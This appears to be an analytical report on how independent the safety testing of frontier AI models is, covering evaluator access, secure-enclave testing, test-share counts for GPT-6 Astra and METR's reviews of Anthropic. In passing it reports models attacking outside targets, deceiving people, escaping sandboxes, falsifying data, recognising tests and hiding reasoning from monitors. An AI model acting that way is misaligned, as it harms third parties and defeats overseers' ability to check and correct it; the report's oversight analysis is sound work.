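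The *Mother Jones* article *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) goes further and argues that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI have the final say on much of what the evaluators examine. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, as the article discloses. The article's standard is fair for a regulator, but no evaluator meets it at Anthropic either, which decided that METR could not see details of model architecture. Anthropic has nevertheless kept its September promise much better than OpenAI has, though only with METR.

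### The dismissals at OpenAI

The restrictions on speaking to staff drew particular attention because OpenAI had fired three safety researchers in October. A spokesperson told CNBC that the researchers had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". All three had been closely involved with the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and one, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators.

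Korbak and Mikita Balesni, another of the three, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He feared OpenAI would cut corners on safety as a result. OpenAI disputed the two men's account and said it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

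The two accounts may overlap, since OpenAI could regard something the researchers told an evaluator as a breach of its information policy. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were justified without knowing what the researchers shared and what they were allowed to share. Even if they were justified, employees now have a reason to be cautious with evaluators, including those on the approved list. A contract that clearly protected staff who answered an evaluator's questions in good faith would reduce that problem.

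After OpenAI announced its four evaluators, all three criticised the terms. Balesni recalled that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why they had to after Altman's public commitment. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. The three know more about the negotiations than most critics, but they are also in a dispute with their former employer.

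### A test in which neither side saw the other's secrets

Some disputes over confidentiality arise because one side normally has to show its secrets to the other. If an evaluator tests a model through the developer's interface, the developer can read the test questions and could train on them. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but it would need the weights, which developers almost never hand over.

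In August 2026, AVERI and Google tried a method that hides both. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, inexpensive model, on unused reserve questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by MLCommons. MINT Research explains that the test took place in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose encrypted memory even the machine's owner cannot read.

Google and AVERI first had to agree on the code that the enclave would run. Each side could hide the parts of its code that it wanted to keep private, but the hidden parts could use only operations from an approved list, none of which could send information over the network. AVERI could therefore approve code it couldn't read, knowing that the code could not leak AVERI's questions.

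The hardware produced a signed statement of what code was running, a step called attestation. Google supplied the encrypted weights and AVERI the encrypted questions. The enclave ran the model on the questions, and only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own private questions about harmful content in Singapore.

The pilot did not fully achieve this design. Rebuilding the model entirely from public software components would have taken too much engineering, so some of Google's code remained closed to inspection, which AVERI knew and accepted. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. An independent party would need to do the signing and verification before the method could protect an evaluator against a dishonest developer.

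Scale is another obstacle, because the model fitted on a single advanced chip and larger models need many. The method's developers have named encrypted clusters of chips as their next goal. The work is still a considerable advance on a 2024 demonstration, which used only five rows of test data and GPT-2, an old and very small model.

The technical report estimates that encryption adds less than 5% to computing costs, which would be less than $5,000 on the $100,000 of model use in the cheaper worked example. Most of the expense comes from negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code. Standard contracts and reusable code could reduce that expense for later tests.

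A secure enclave can protect a fixed set of questions, but evaluators cannot use it to interview staff or learn what happened during training. It also does not determine what the public learns, because the two sides agree in advance who will receive the results. In this case, AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and they published the method but no safety score for the model.

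## How to count the independent share of a model's testing

A reader can judge how far to trust an evaluator by checking its ties and contract, but developers usually run most of the tests in a system card themselves. To measure the independent share, a reader can list every safety test in the card and count the independent ones. The share depends heavily on which total the reader divides by, and for one recent model it could be 80%, 30% or zero.

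### Rules for the count

Each test gets an entry that records who designed it, who ran it, who paid for it, whether it took place before release, and whether the outside evaluator published its own account. Any item without a public answer is marked "unknown", as in the checklist for evaluators.

A developer that runs someone else's test can change how it is marked, so it's worth recording who designed a test separately from who ran it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes such a case with SEC-Bench Pro, a public test of finding flaws in software. OpenAI thought the public marking program could not reliably trace a flaw to its source, so it added an AI agent to audit each attempt. This may well have made the marking more accurate, and OpenAI reported the change to the test's maintainer, but it meant that OpenAI both ran the test and decided what counted as success.

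The reader also needs a rule for what counts as one test. In the example below, a test counts as one if the card describes it separately, and a suite counts as one if the card describes it as a whole. Further analysis of transcripts from a test already on the list does not count as another test.

### The count for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The count covers five areas of its system card: alignment (whether the model stays within its limits), monitorability (whether monitors could catch it misbehaving), biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. It leaves out tests of everyday matters such as health advice, tests of the safeguards around the model, and the appendices on later products.

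The table has no columns for timing or funder because all the outside tests took place before release and the card's descriptions of them don't include who paid.

| Area | Run by | Tests | Number | Designed by | Separate account published? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment | OpenAI | Blocked commands; warnings; planted targets; honesty about coding; broken search tool; workplace tasks; messages from other agents; simulated internal use | 8 | OpenAI | |
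| Alignment | AISI | Attacks on outside software projects; sabotage of safety research | 2 | AISI | Unknown |
| Alignment | Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage in six settings | 1 | Apollo Research | Unknown |
| Monitorability | OpenAI | Standard suite; control of written reasoning; sabotage of OpenAI's systems; sandbox escape; awareness of monitors; hiding ability; manipulating monitorability scores; hidden mathematics | 8 | Mostly OpenAI | |
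| Monitorability | AISI | Mathematics without written reasoning; control of reasoning; legibility; availability of summaries | 4 | Mostly AISI | Unknown |
| Biological and chemical | OpenAI | Virology; published protocols; tacit knowledge; unpublished protocols; virus shells; protein function; coronavirus cell entry; virus evolution; protein binding; DNA design | 10 | OpenAI, SecureBio, Dyno Therapeutics and others | |
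| Biological and chemical | SecureBio | Two virology tests; pathogen knowledge; a test called WCB; reproducing AI models for biology; protein design; evading DNA screening | 7 | Mostly SecureBio | Yes, at least on its working conditions |
| Cyberattacks | OpenAI | ExploitBench; a newer internal version; SEC-Bench Pro; ExploitGym; SRE-Bench; Sandbox Bench; attacks on a browser; attacks on an operating system | 8 | Four public benchmarks; the rest OpenAI | |
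| Cyberattacks | Irregular | FrontierCyber; CyScenarioBench; Atomic Challenges | 3 | Irregular | Unknown |
| Self-improvement | OpenAI | Research debugging; KernelGen 1P; NanoGPT; PostTrainBench Lite; MLE-Bench Revised | 5 | Mostly OpenAI | |
| Total | | | 56 | | |

Outside evaluators ran 17 of the 56 tests, or 30%. OpenAI ran the other 39, but outsiders designed at least six of those: SecureBio's virology questions, a test from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, and four public hacking benchmarks. If the outside evaluators designed all the tests they ran, outsiders designed at least 23 of the 56, or 41%.

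The 30% share also depends on what counts as one test. If Apollo Research's six settings counted as six tests, the outside share would rise to 22 of 61, or 36%. If each outside evaluator's work in an area counted as a single test, the share would fall to 5 of 44, or 11%. Comparing two cards therefore requires applying the same rule to both, and anyone who publishes a share should also publish the list of tests used to calculate it.

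### Why the denominator matters

Counting the independent share of all tests gives a simple check of whether the model reports that its search tool is broken the same weight as a test that determines which safeguards the developer must use. It is often more useful to count the share of risk areas that had at least one outside test, or the independent share of decisive tests, meaning those on which the developer bases its judgement about a capability threshold.

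OpenAI made three such judgements about Astra. It decided from eight of its own tests that the model had reached the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons but not the Critical one. It decided that the model had reached Critical for cyberattacks after eight tests of its own and three by Irregular. It decided from five of its own tests that the model had not reached High for self-improvement. Outsiders therefore ran three of the 24 decisive tests.

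| Share | Any outside evaluator | Outside evaluator known to take no money from developers | All three conditions for independence confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests | 17 of 56 (30%) | 6 of 56 (11%) | 0% |
| Risk areas with at least one test | 4 of 5 (80%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0% |
| Decisive tests | 3 of 24 (13%) | 0 of 24 (0%) | 0% |

The middle column includes only AISI. Apollo Research and SecureBio take some payments from developers, and it is unclear whether OpenAI paid Irregular. The last column requires independence in money, method and publication. The card doesn't give enough information about publication rights to confirm that any of the 17 tests meets that standard. Some may, so the strict share of tests is between zero and 30%.

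Choosing which tests count as decisive is also partly a judgement. OpenAI considered outside testing alongside its own biology tests, and including SecureBio's seven tests would make the independent share 10 of 31, or 32%. A narrower rule would include only tests for which OpenAI mentions an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests the model has crossed a line. There are nine of these, excluding two biology tests that OpenAI was retiring, and OpenAI ran them all.

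It matters which decisions had no outside testing. OpenAI's conclusion about cyberattacks required it to strengthen its safeguards. Its experts had watched Astra break into a widely used browser, taking 29 hours on a version that lacked some protections and then another 12 on the official release. On one of Irregular's tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI was therefore stricter with itself than Irregular's results alone would have required.

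OpenAI's conclusion about self-improvement spared it extra safeguards, and no outsider tested that conclusion. OpenAI may have been right, but an independent check would have been most useful here. The gap seems to have continued with the next major version. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi) that GPT-6.2 Astra reached the High threshold for self-improvement. He names several outside evaluators for biology and hacking, including a new one, Sequitur Research, but for self-improvement he lists only the same five tests and no outside evaluator.

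### What the outside tests added

An outside test can be valuable even if it barely changes the independent share. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test that gave models very difficult hacking problems and planted easier targets that were off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 55% of attempts and Astra never did. AISI then put Astra in simulated hacking tests where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts, or 12%. In some attempts it wrote malicious code for other people's software projects or created fake identities to deceive their developers.

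When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly in its instructions, the number fell to 2 of 500. Astra also often suspected it was in a simulation, and AISI could not tell how much that had affected its behaviour. The two tests are too different for AISI's result to contradict OpenAI's, but someone who read only OpenAI's would have seen a rate of zero.

Outsiders can also check a developer's scores by repeating its tests. Astra scored 55.8% on SecureBio's virology questions when OpenAI ran them, or 63.1% if refusals counted as correct answers. SecureBio, which leaves refused questions out altogether, reported 57.8%. Applying its method to OpenAI's figures gives about 60%:

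55.8 ÷ (100 − 7.3) ≈ 0.60

The difference between OpenAI's two scores, 7.3, is the share of questions the model refused. The two organisations' results are close enough to suggest that OpenAI ran the test properly. OpenAI and AISI also both found that Astra could control its written reasoning much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which would make it easier for Astra to hide its intentions from a monitor.

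Other outside tests deserve less weight. Apollo Research had access to Astra for three days, only two of them at full speed. It found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 attempts at one task, but references to being tested appeared in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long the model was allowed to reason. Apollo Research concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. AISI, which tested monitorability, did not have time to finish its tests of Astra working as an agent and made no claim about how easily the model could be monitored overall. Both areas still count as covered in the 80%.

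### Claude Mythos 5.2 by comparison

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards, in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists three outside evaluators that tested the model before release: AISI, METR and a firm called Frontier Design. Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing for Mythos 5.1.

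Three outside groups tested Mythos 5.2, compared with four that tested Astra in the areas counted above. METR tested Mythos 5.2 for its ability to automate AI research, the area in which no outside group tested Astra. A reader who cares most about that risk would rate Anthropic's outside testing higher, whatever the overall share.

METR's test is hard to classify, though. thezvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research at Anthropic. Some of the evidence METR listed came from Anthropic, including a report that the model could solve most of a set of research tasks that each represented about a month of academic work. METR also tested an early version that was better at AI research than the released one. That difference made the test more cautious, but a reader should still record it, because a later test could use a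 version that is weaker than the released one.

A share of decisive tests is harder to work out for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Mowshowitz complains that it's unclear which biology or hacking results would have led Anthropic to conclude that the model had crossed the next threshold. If no result would settle the question, no test is decisive. For automated research, the main evidence was an estimate that AI progress had become 1.88 times as fast (95% interval 1.62 to 2.28). The threshold was a doubling, which 32 of 100 recalculations reached. This estimate comes from a trend across many models, so it does not fit into a list of tests of one model.

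The choice of what to count as a test can also easily distort the result. According to Anthropic's card, the company put the model through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. If each scenario counted as a test, Anthropic's share of the testing would be close to 100%, however much METR and AISI had done.

Developers do not always name the outside evaluators in their system cards. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic disclosed that "a partner" had seen the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside the sandbox. This was a real finding by an outsider, but the reader has to record the evaluator as "unknown" and cannot apply the independence checklist.

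### What broader studies have found

Studies that cover many developers mostly measure disclosure, which is related to independence but not the same. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024, although the indicators and the set of companies had changed. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. A company could do well on most of these indicators without using an outside evaluator, but if it discloses very little, readers can't work out how much of its testing was independent.

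The AI Safety Index, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, covers testing more directly. Its July 2025 edition graded seven companies and found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale harm. For the other four, even a high outside share of such testing would have meant little. The December 2025 edition covered eight companies, and the best overall grade was a C+.

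The Future of Life Institute also sends companies a survey, and the answers can fill gaps in a system card. In *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI stated that it had given outside assessors early checkpoints and final launch candidates of its o3 model, and it named the US and UK government institutes among its testers.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), the largest comparison of developers' tests with outside tests, covers social impact, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. It draws on 186 reports that developers published with their models and 183 outside sources published after release. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues found that developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and that it had declined over time on bias and environmental impact. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and differences in performance more broadly and rigorously.

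Outsiders seem to do much of the useful work on social impact, but most of it never appears in a system card. They can study bias through a product that anyone can use, whereas testing whether an unreleased model would help with weapons requires the developer's cooperation. The study also found that only developers can report with authority on some subjects, such as the sources of their training data and the makeup of their computing infrastructure. The independent share for social impact is therefore unlikely to resemble the share for dangerous capabilities.

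More recent work on system cards has used small samples. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research centre Simula, compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula assessed how transparent and verifiable the documents were but did not test the models. Repeating a count like the one for Astra for every major release, under the same rules, would show whether the outside share was rising.

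### What the count misses

A system card includes only the tests that the developer chose to report. If CAISI had run 10 more tests of Astra in the same five areas and kept the results secret, counting them would raise the outside share from 30% to 41% (27 of 66). If OpenAI had instead run 50 more tests without reporting them, the outside share would fall to 16% (17 of 106). The first case is realistic because CAISI stopped publishing its assessments in June. The second is at least as likely, because developers test their models throughout training.

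Outside results also sometimes appear somewhere other than the card. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. AISI's published account also covered the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which had succeeded in every attempt it finished. The GPT-6 Astra card does not include that test among its capability tests, so a reader who relied on the card alone would miss one of the clearest outside findings about the model.

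Even a well-documented outside test may not cover the version the public uses. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test whether GPT-5.5's final safeguards worked before OpenAI released the model. OpenAI said that its own campaigns of outside testing had confirmed that the safeguards worked. A row marked "before release" should therefore also note which version the evaluator had. Some versions get no card of their own. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro.

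Models that a company uses only internally may not get a card. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, it already had a stronger internal model. METR had examined that model's effect on the pace of research at Anthropic, but a count based on released models' cards would not include this work. The same problem applies to the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

Developers also drop tests, sometimes for good reasons. With Astra, OpenAI retired two hacking tests that had become too easy. It also reported results from two biology tests for the last time before retiring them. In one of these, some versions of the model had worked out from a variable's name how many correct answers to expect. OpenAI explained these decisions, so readers can judge them. If a developer quietly drops a test after a bad result, a reader might notice by comparing the card with the previous one. But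 if the developer had never reported the test before, nobody outside would know it existed.

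## Whether a safety policy can stand in for measurement

Most people can see only a developer's safety policy and the test results the developer chooses to publish. In 2026, METR read some of Anthropic's unpublished evidence and compared it with what the company had told the public. People disagree about how much a published policy is worth without this kind of check.

### The disagreement

Some people value policies because they create a demand for tests. METR, an early supporter, explained in September 2023 why it found responsible scaling policies promising for reducing catastrophic risks. A developer that writes down a threshold has to find out whether its models have crossed it, and it commits to this before knowing whether the answer will be convenient. For example, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote Anthropic's first report on the risk of sabotage by its own models as practice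 for obligations that the company's policy might later impose. Anthropic published the report in October 2025 and released METR's review alongside it.

Others think that a policy without outside measurement only reports what a company intends to do. The Federation of American Scientists makes a similar argument in calling for an independent clearinghouse for evaluations. Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic dropped its promises to stop unilaterally supports this view, because a company that can rewrite its policy is not firmly bound by it. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, wrote that reviewers form a clearer picture when they have more access.

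A more pessimistic view is that current tests are too weak to settle much, whoever runs them. METR's policy director said in 2024 that the tests were not ready, and in January 2025 METR argued that testing models before release did not adequately manage their risks. METR now describes the abilities most relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure". Anthropic gives a similar reason for not naming decisive tests in advance.

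METR and Anthropic each hold more than one of these views, which is reasonable because a policy can prompt useful tests that are still too imprecise to show whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has usually agreed with Anthropic's conclusions about risk but criticised the evidence for them. In its review of the 2025 pilot report, METR (2025) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not clearly reveal. METR considered this unlikely, and the possibility only slightly reduced its confidence.

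METR had more serious objections to the February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. METR wrote in May that it would probably have disagreed with this conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. Besides the weaknesses of the staff survey, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up AI research before it could fully automate that research.

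METR still accepted the conclusion because better evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field. Someone who trusted the February report would have been right about the risk but would have overestimated how well Anthropic had supported its conclusion.

METR published two versions of its May review, one of the report as first received and one covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make. It also asked for a larger survey with more detailed answers and for evidence that would give earlier warning. In August, after these reviews, Anthropic discussed research that AI had accelerated but not fully automated. It reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early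 Signs* (2026).

METR's criticism may have prompted some of this, but Anthropic had other reasons. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish said Anthropic had started the work behind METR's November assessment earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating.

The August report is the clearest case of a gap between a company's public account and its private one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less certain, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that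 one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

| Anthropic's account | What METR found |
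| --- | --- |
| October 2025: sabotage risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low | Agreed that it was low; thought the tests could miss some misaligned reasoning |
| February 2026: risk from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate |
| August 2026, public version: AI speeds up research, but by less than a factor of 2 | Agreed that catastrophic risk was low; found that the report understated the acceleration |
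| 10 November 2026: threshold met, based on expected progress | Had estimated five days earlier that progress was about twice as fast as before |

The public statement in August was not false, since Anthropic's best estimate was below 2. But most readers would have assumed the estimate was lower than 1.97, and they could not have known from the statement that Anthropic thought it might already have passed 2. Anthropic had made the measurement, but the published summary left out how close the estimate was to 2 and how uncertain it was. An outsider could learn this by reading the full report, which takes much less work than running a new evaluation.

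### How METR estimated the acceleration

METR's review of the August report was part of a larger investigation of research at Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing, surveys and about 15 interviews with staff. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models. It chose its own methods but analysed Anthropic's measurements, so its estimate depends on their accuracy.

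The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR fitted a trend to the scores of successive models before October 2025 and another to the scores since then:

acceleration = rate of increase since October 2025 ÷ rate of increase before October 2025

The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models. Brinsa reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and that METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

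If Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, the later increase looks larger than it should. For example, if a more typical earlier rate were 10% higher, the estimate of 1.9 would fall to about 1.7.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz reports that including recent unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He argues that someone looking only at public models could still believe the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump when Mythos appeared. An evaluator that tests only released models could therefore measure each one well and still get the trend wrong.

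Besides using the index, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October 2026.

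The interviews and surveys supported this picture but could not establish a precise figure. One researcher said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. If those answers were a good measure of progress, Anthropic's models should have been improving much faster than METR found.

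The estimate was still informative to people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz himself was not surprised by METR's result, and points out that Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier.

### What the redactions cost

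METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It told METR it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and tell readers which ones depended on redacted evidence, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

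McCandlish admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. This is a good reason to hide how Anthropic speeds up its research but a weaker reason to hide evidence of how much faster the research has become, though the two may be hard to separate. METR found it difficult even to describe some of the redactions without revealing what they covered.

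Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should subpoena the full report. A government body that could keep it secret could then check METR's reasoning without helping competitors. Without such a check, the public is trusting METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement because METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer.

### Anthropic's threshold statement

Anthropic's statements about its threshold for a doubling in the pace of AI progress changed quickly in November 2026:

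- On 2 November, Anthropic warned in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 5 November, METR published its assessment and its review of the August report.
- On 9 November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. In the system card, it did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain.
- On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended filing that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

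Zinner points out that the last two statements can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. Anthropic also said that it had not based its decision on what it had observed in current models.

Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold, based on her reading of its policy and her colleagues' assessment. In its more cautious formal review, METR found it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed it.

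They may disagree partly because the speed-up depends on what the current pace is compared with. Suppose the pace has doubled from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2, so AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been:

2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.7

The policy requires a comparison with past progress and an estimate of what progress would be without much help from AI, so people who accept all of METR's figures could still disagree about whether Anthropic has met the threshold. This ambiguity might excuse the wording of the August report, which was about how much AI was helping, but it does not explain why Anthropic left its doubts out of the public version.

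METR's work may have prompted Anthropic's statement of 10 November. Anthropic had to review METR's findings for redactions, so it knew about them before they were public. However, three days before METR published, Anthropic had warned investors that it was close to the threshold. It also had a reason to be careful whatever METR found, because a company can face legal claims if it misleads investors in a prospectus.

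The statement did not commit Anthropic to slowing down. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* lists the expected responses as wider monitoring of what models do, stronger security and more testing for vulnerabilities. McCandlish also promised new safety measures and Anthropic's own analysis of how fast it was progressing.

Dario Amodei wrote in September that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Observer, *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026). But according to Mowshowitz's reading of the company's filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic will host embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Even a much more precise estimate than METR's would not have changed that condition.

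The timing also limited what METR could achieve. It published its view of the mid-July models 113 days later. By then, Anthropic had finished training two more internal models. If progress was twice as fast as before, that delay was equivalent to about seven and a half months of progress at the old rate.

### Google DeepMind's account, without an outside estimate

In October 2026, Google DeepMind also reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

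In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. He may have been describing later work, or AI may have contributed a lot without changing the overall trend. Outsiders can't tell which, because there appears to be no outside estimate of Google DeepMind's pace comparable to the one METR made for Anthropic. Google took part in METR's pilot in the spring, but the pilot was about whether AI agents inside the company might act against its intentions.

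Anthropic understated its progress, but Google DeepMind may not have, since the two companies may really be advancing at different rates. Still, Anthropic's August report shows that a developer can publish a defensible figure and leave readers with the wrong impression, so Google DeepMind's report deserves less confidence than it would if an outsider had seen the data behind it.

### Whether test results change decisions

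An outside measurement is most useful if someone acts on it. The US government restricted or delayed models from both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, and its own testers seem to have had little to do with either decision.

The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI, which is part of the department, appears to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline. Its director at the time, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the model's technical abilities and later met Anthropic and administration officials. But Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Wiles and Bessent then pressed the Commerce Department to work with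 Anthropic on restoring access.

CAISI also played only a marginal role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Transformer relies partly on anonymous sources, and CAISI's findings may have influenced officials in ways they did not disclose. Still, there is no public sign that any particular test result led the government to restrict either company's models or to lift those restrictions.

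One reason may be that the government had CAISI's test results but no published rule connecting them to decisions, the opposite problem from a developer with a policy and no good tests. If the government had said in advance that it would restrict any model that could complete a certain kind of attack, officials would have found the results hard to ignore. Without such a rule, the results were one more consideration for officials who were already arguing about trade, security and relations with Anthropic.

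No developer appears to have publicly delayed a release because of an outside test. The documented effects are smaller. For example, Google made Gemini less willing to promote violence after FAR.AI reported the problem.

Many outside reviews also arrive too late to affect a release. METR reviewed Anthropic's February report on 8 May, when Opus 4.6 was already in use. METR's November assessment appeared four days before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, but METR had not designed it to test whether that release was safe. These reviews are more likely to affect the next report or the next model, and should be judged partly on that.

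Outside tests can reveal things that would be hard to predict from a policy. In July 2026, AISI saw Claude Mythos 5 deceive and attack people outside the test environment during a test with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic had a detailed policy on misaligned models at the time, but nobody could tell from its existence that this model would behave that way under those conditions.

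### How far present tests can be trusted

METR's finding that progress has doubled applies to clearly specified tasks that can be graded automatically or with a language model. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, note METR's warning that progress may be slower on messier work. AI researchers need to choose which experiments are worth running, and a benchmark may not measure that ability at all.

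METR had seen a similar problem in 2025, when it compared two ways of grading code written by AI agents. The code often passed automated tests but very rarely passed METR's manual review. A developer that looked only at the automated scores would have greatly overestimated how much of the code was usable.

Experiments with people avoid some of these problems but have others. In early 2025, METR had experienced software developers do some tasks with AI tools and others without. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). When METR repeated the work, it cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who took part. It also could not reliably record how long each task took when a developer ran several AI agents at once.

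Based on conversations with participants, METR (2026) believes AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but it considers its new data "only very weak evidence" of how much more. The lower pay let METR buy three times as many hours for the same money, but the change in the sample made those hours less valuable.

If a model behaves well because it knows it is being tested, repeating the test will make the results more precise but won't show how the model behaves when it isn't being tested. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Opus 4.6, METR warned that the model's ability to recognise tests might have weakened Anthropic's assessment of its alignment. METR also noted some misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. It found the evidence generally clear, so the problem was mainly with what the tests could establish.

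Anthropic acknowledges some of these limits. Its best task-based tests of automated research had become too easy by August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent reading of the company's report. The company also warned investors in a filing that some abilities "may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

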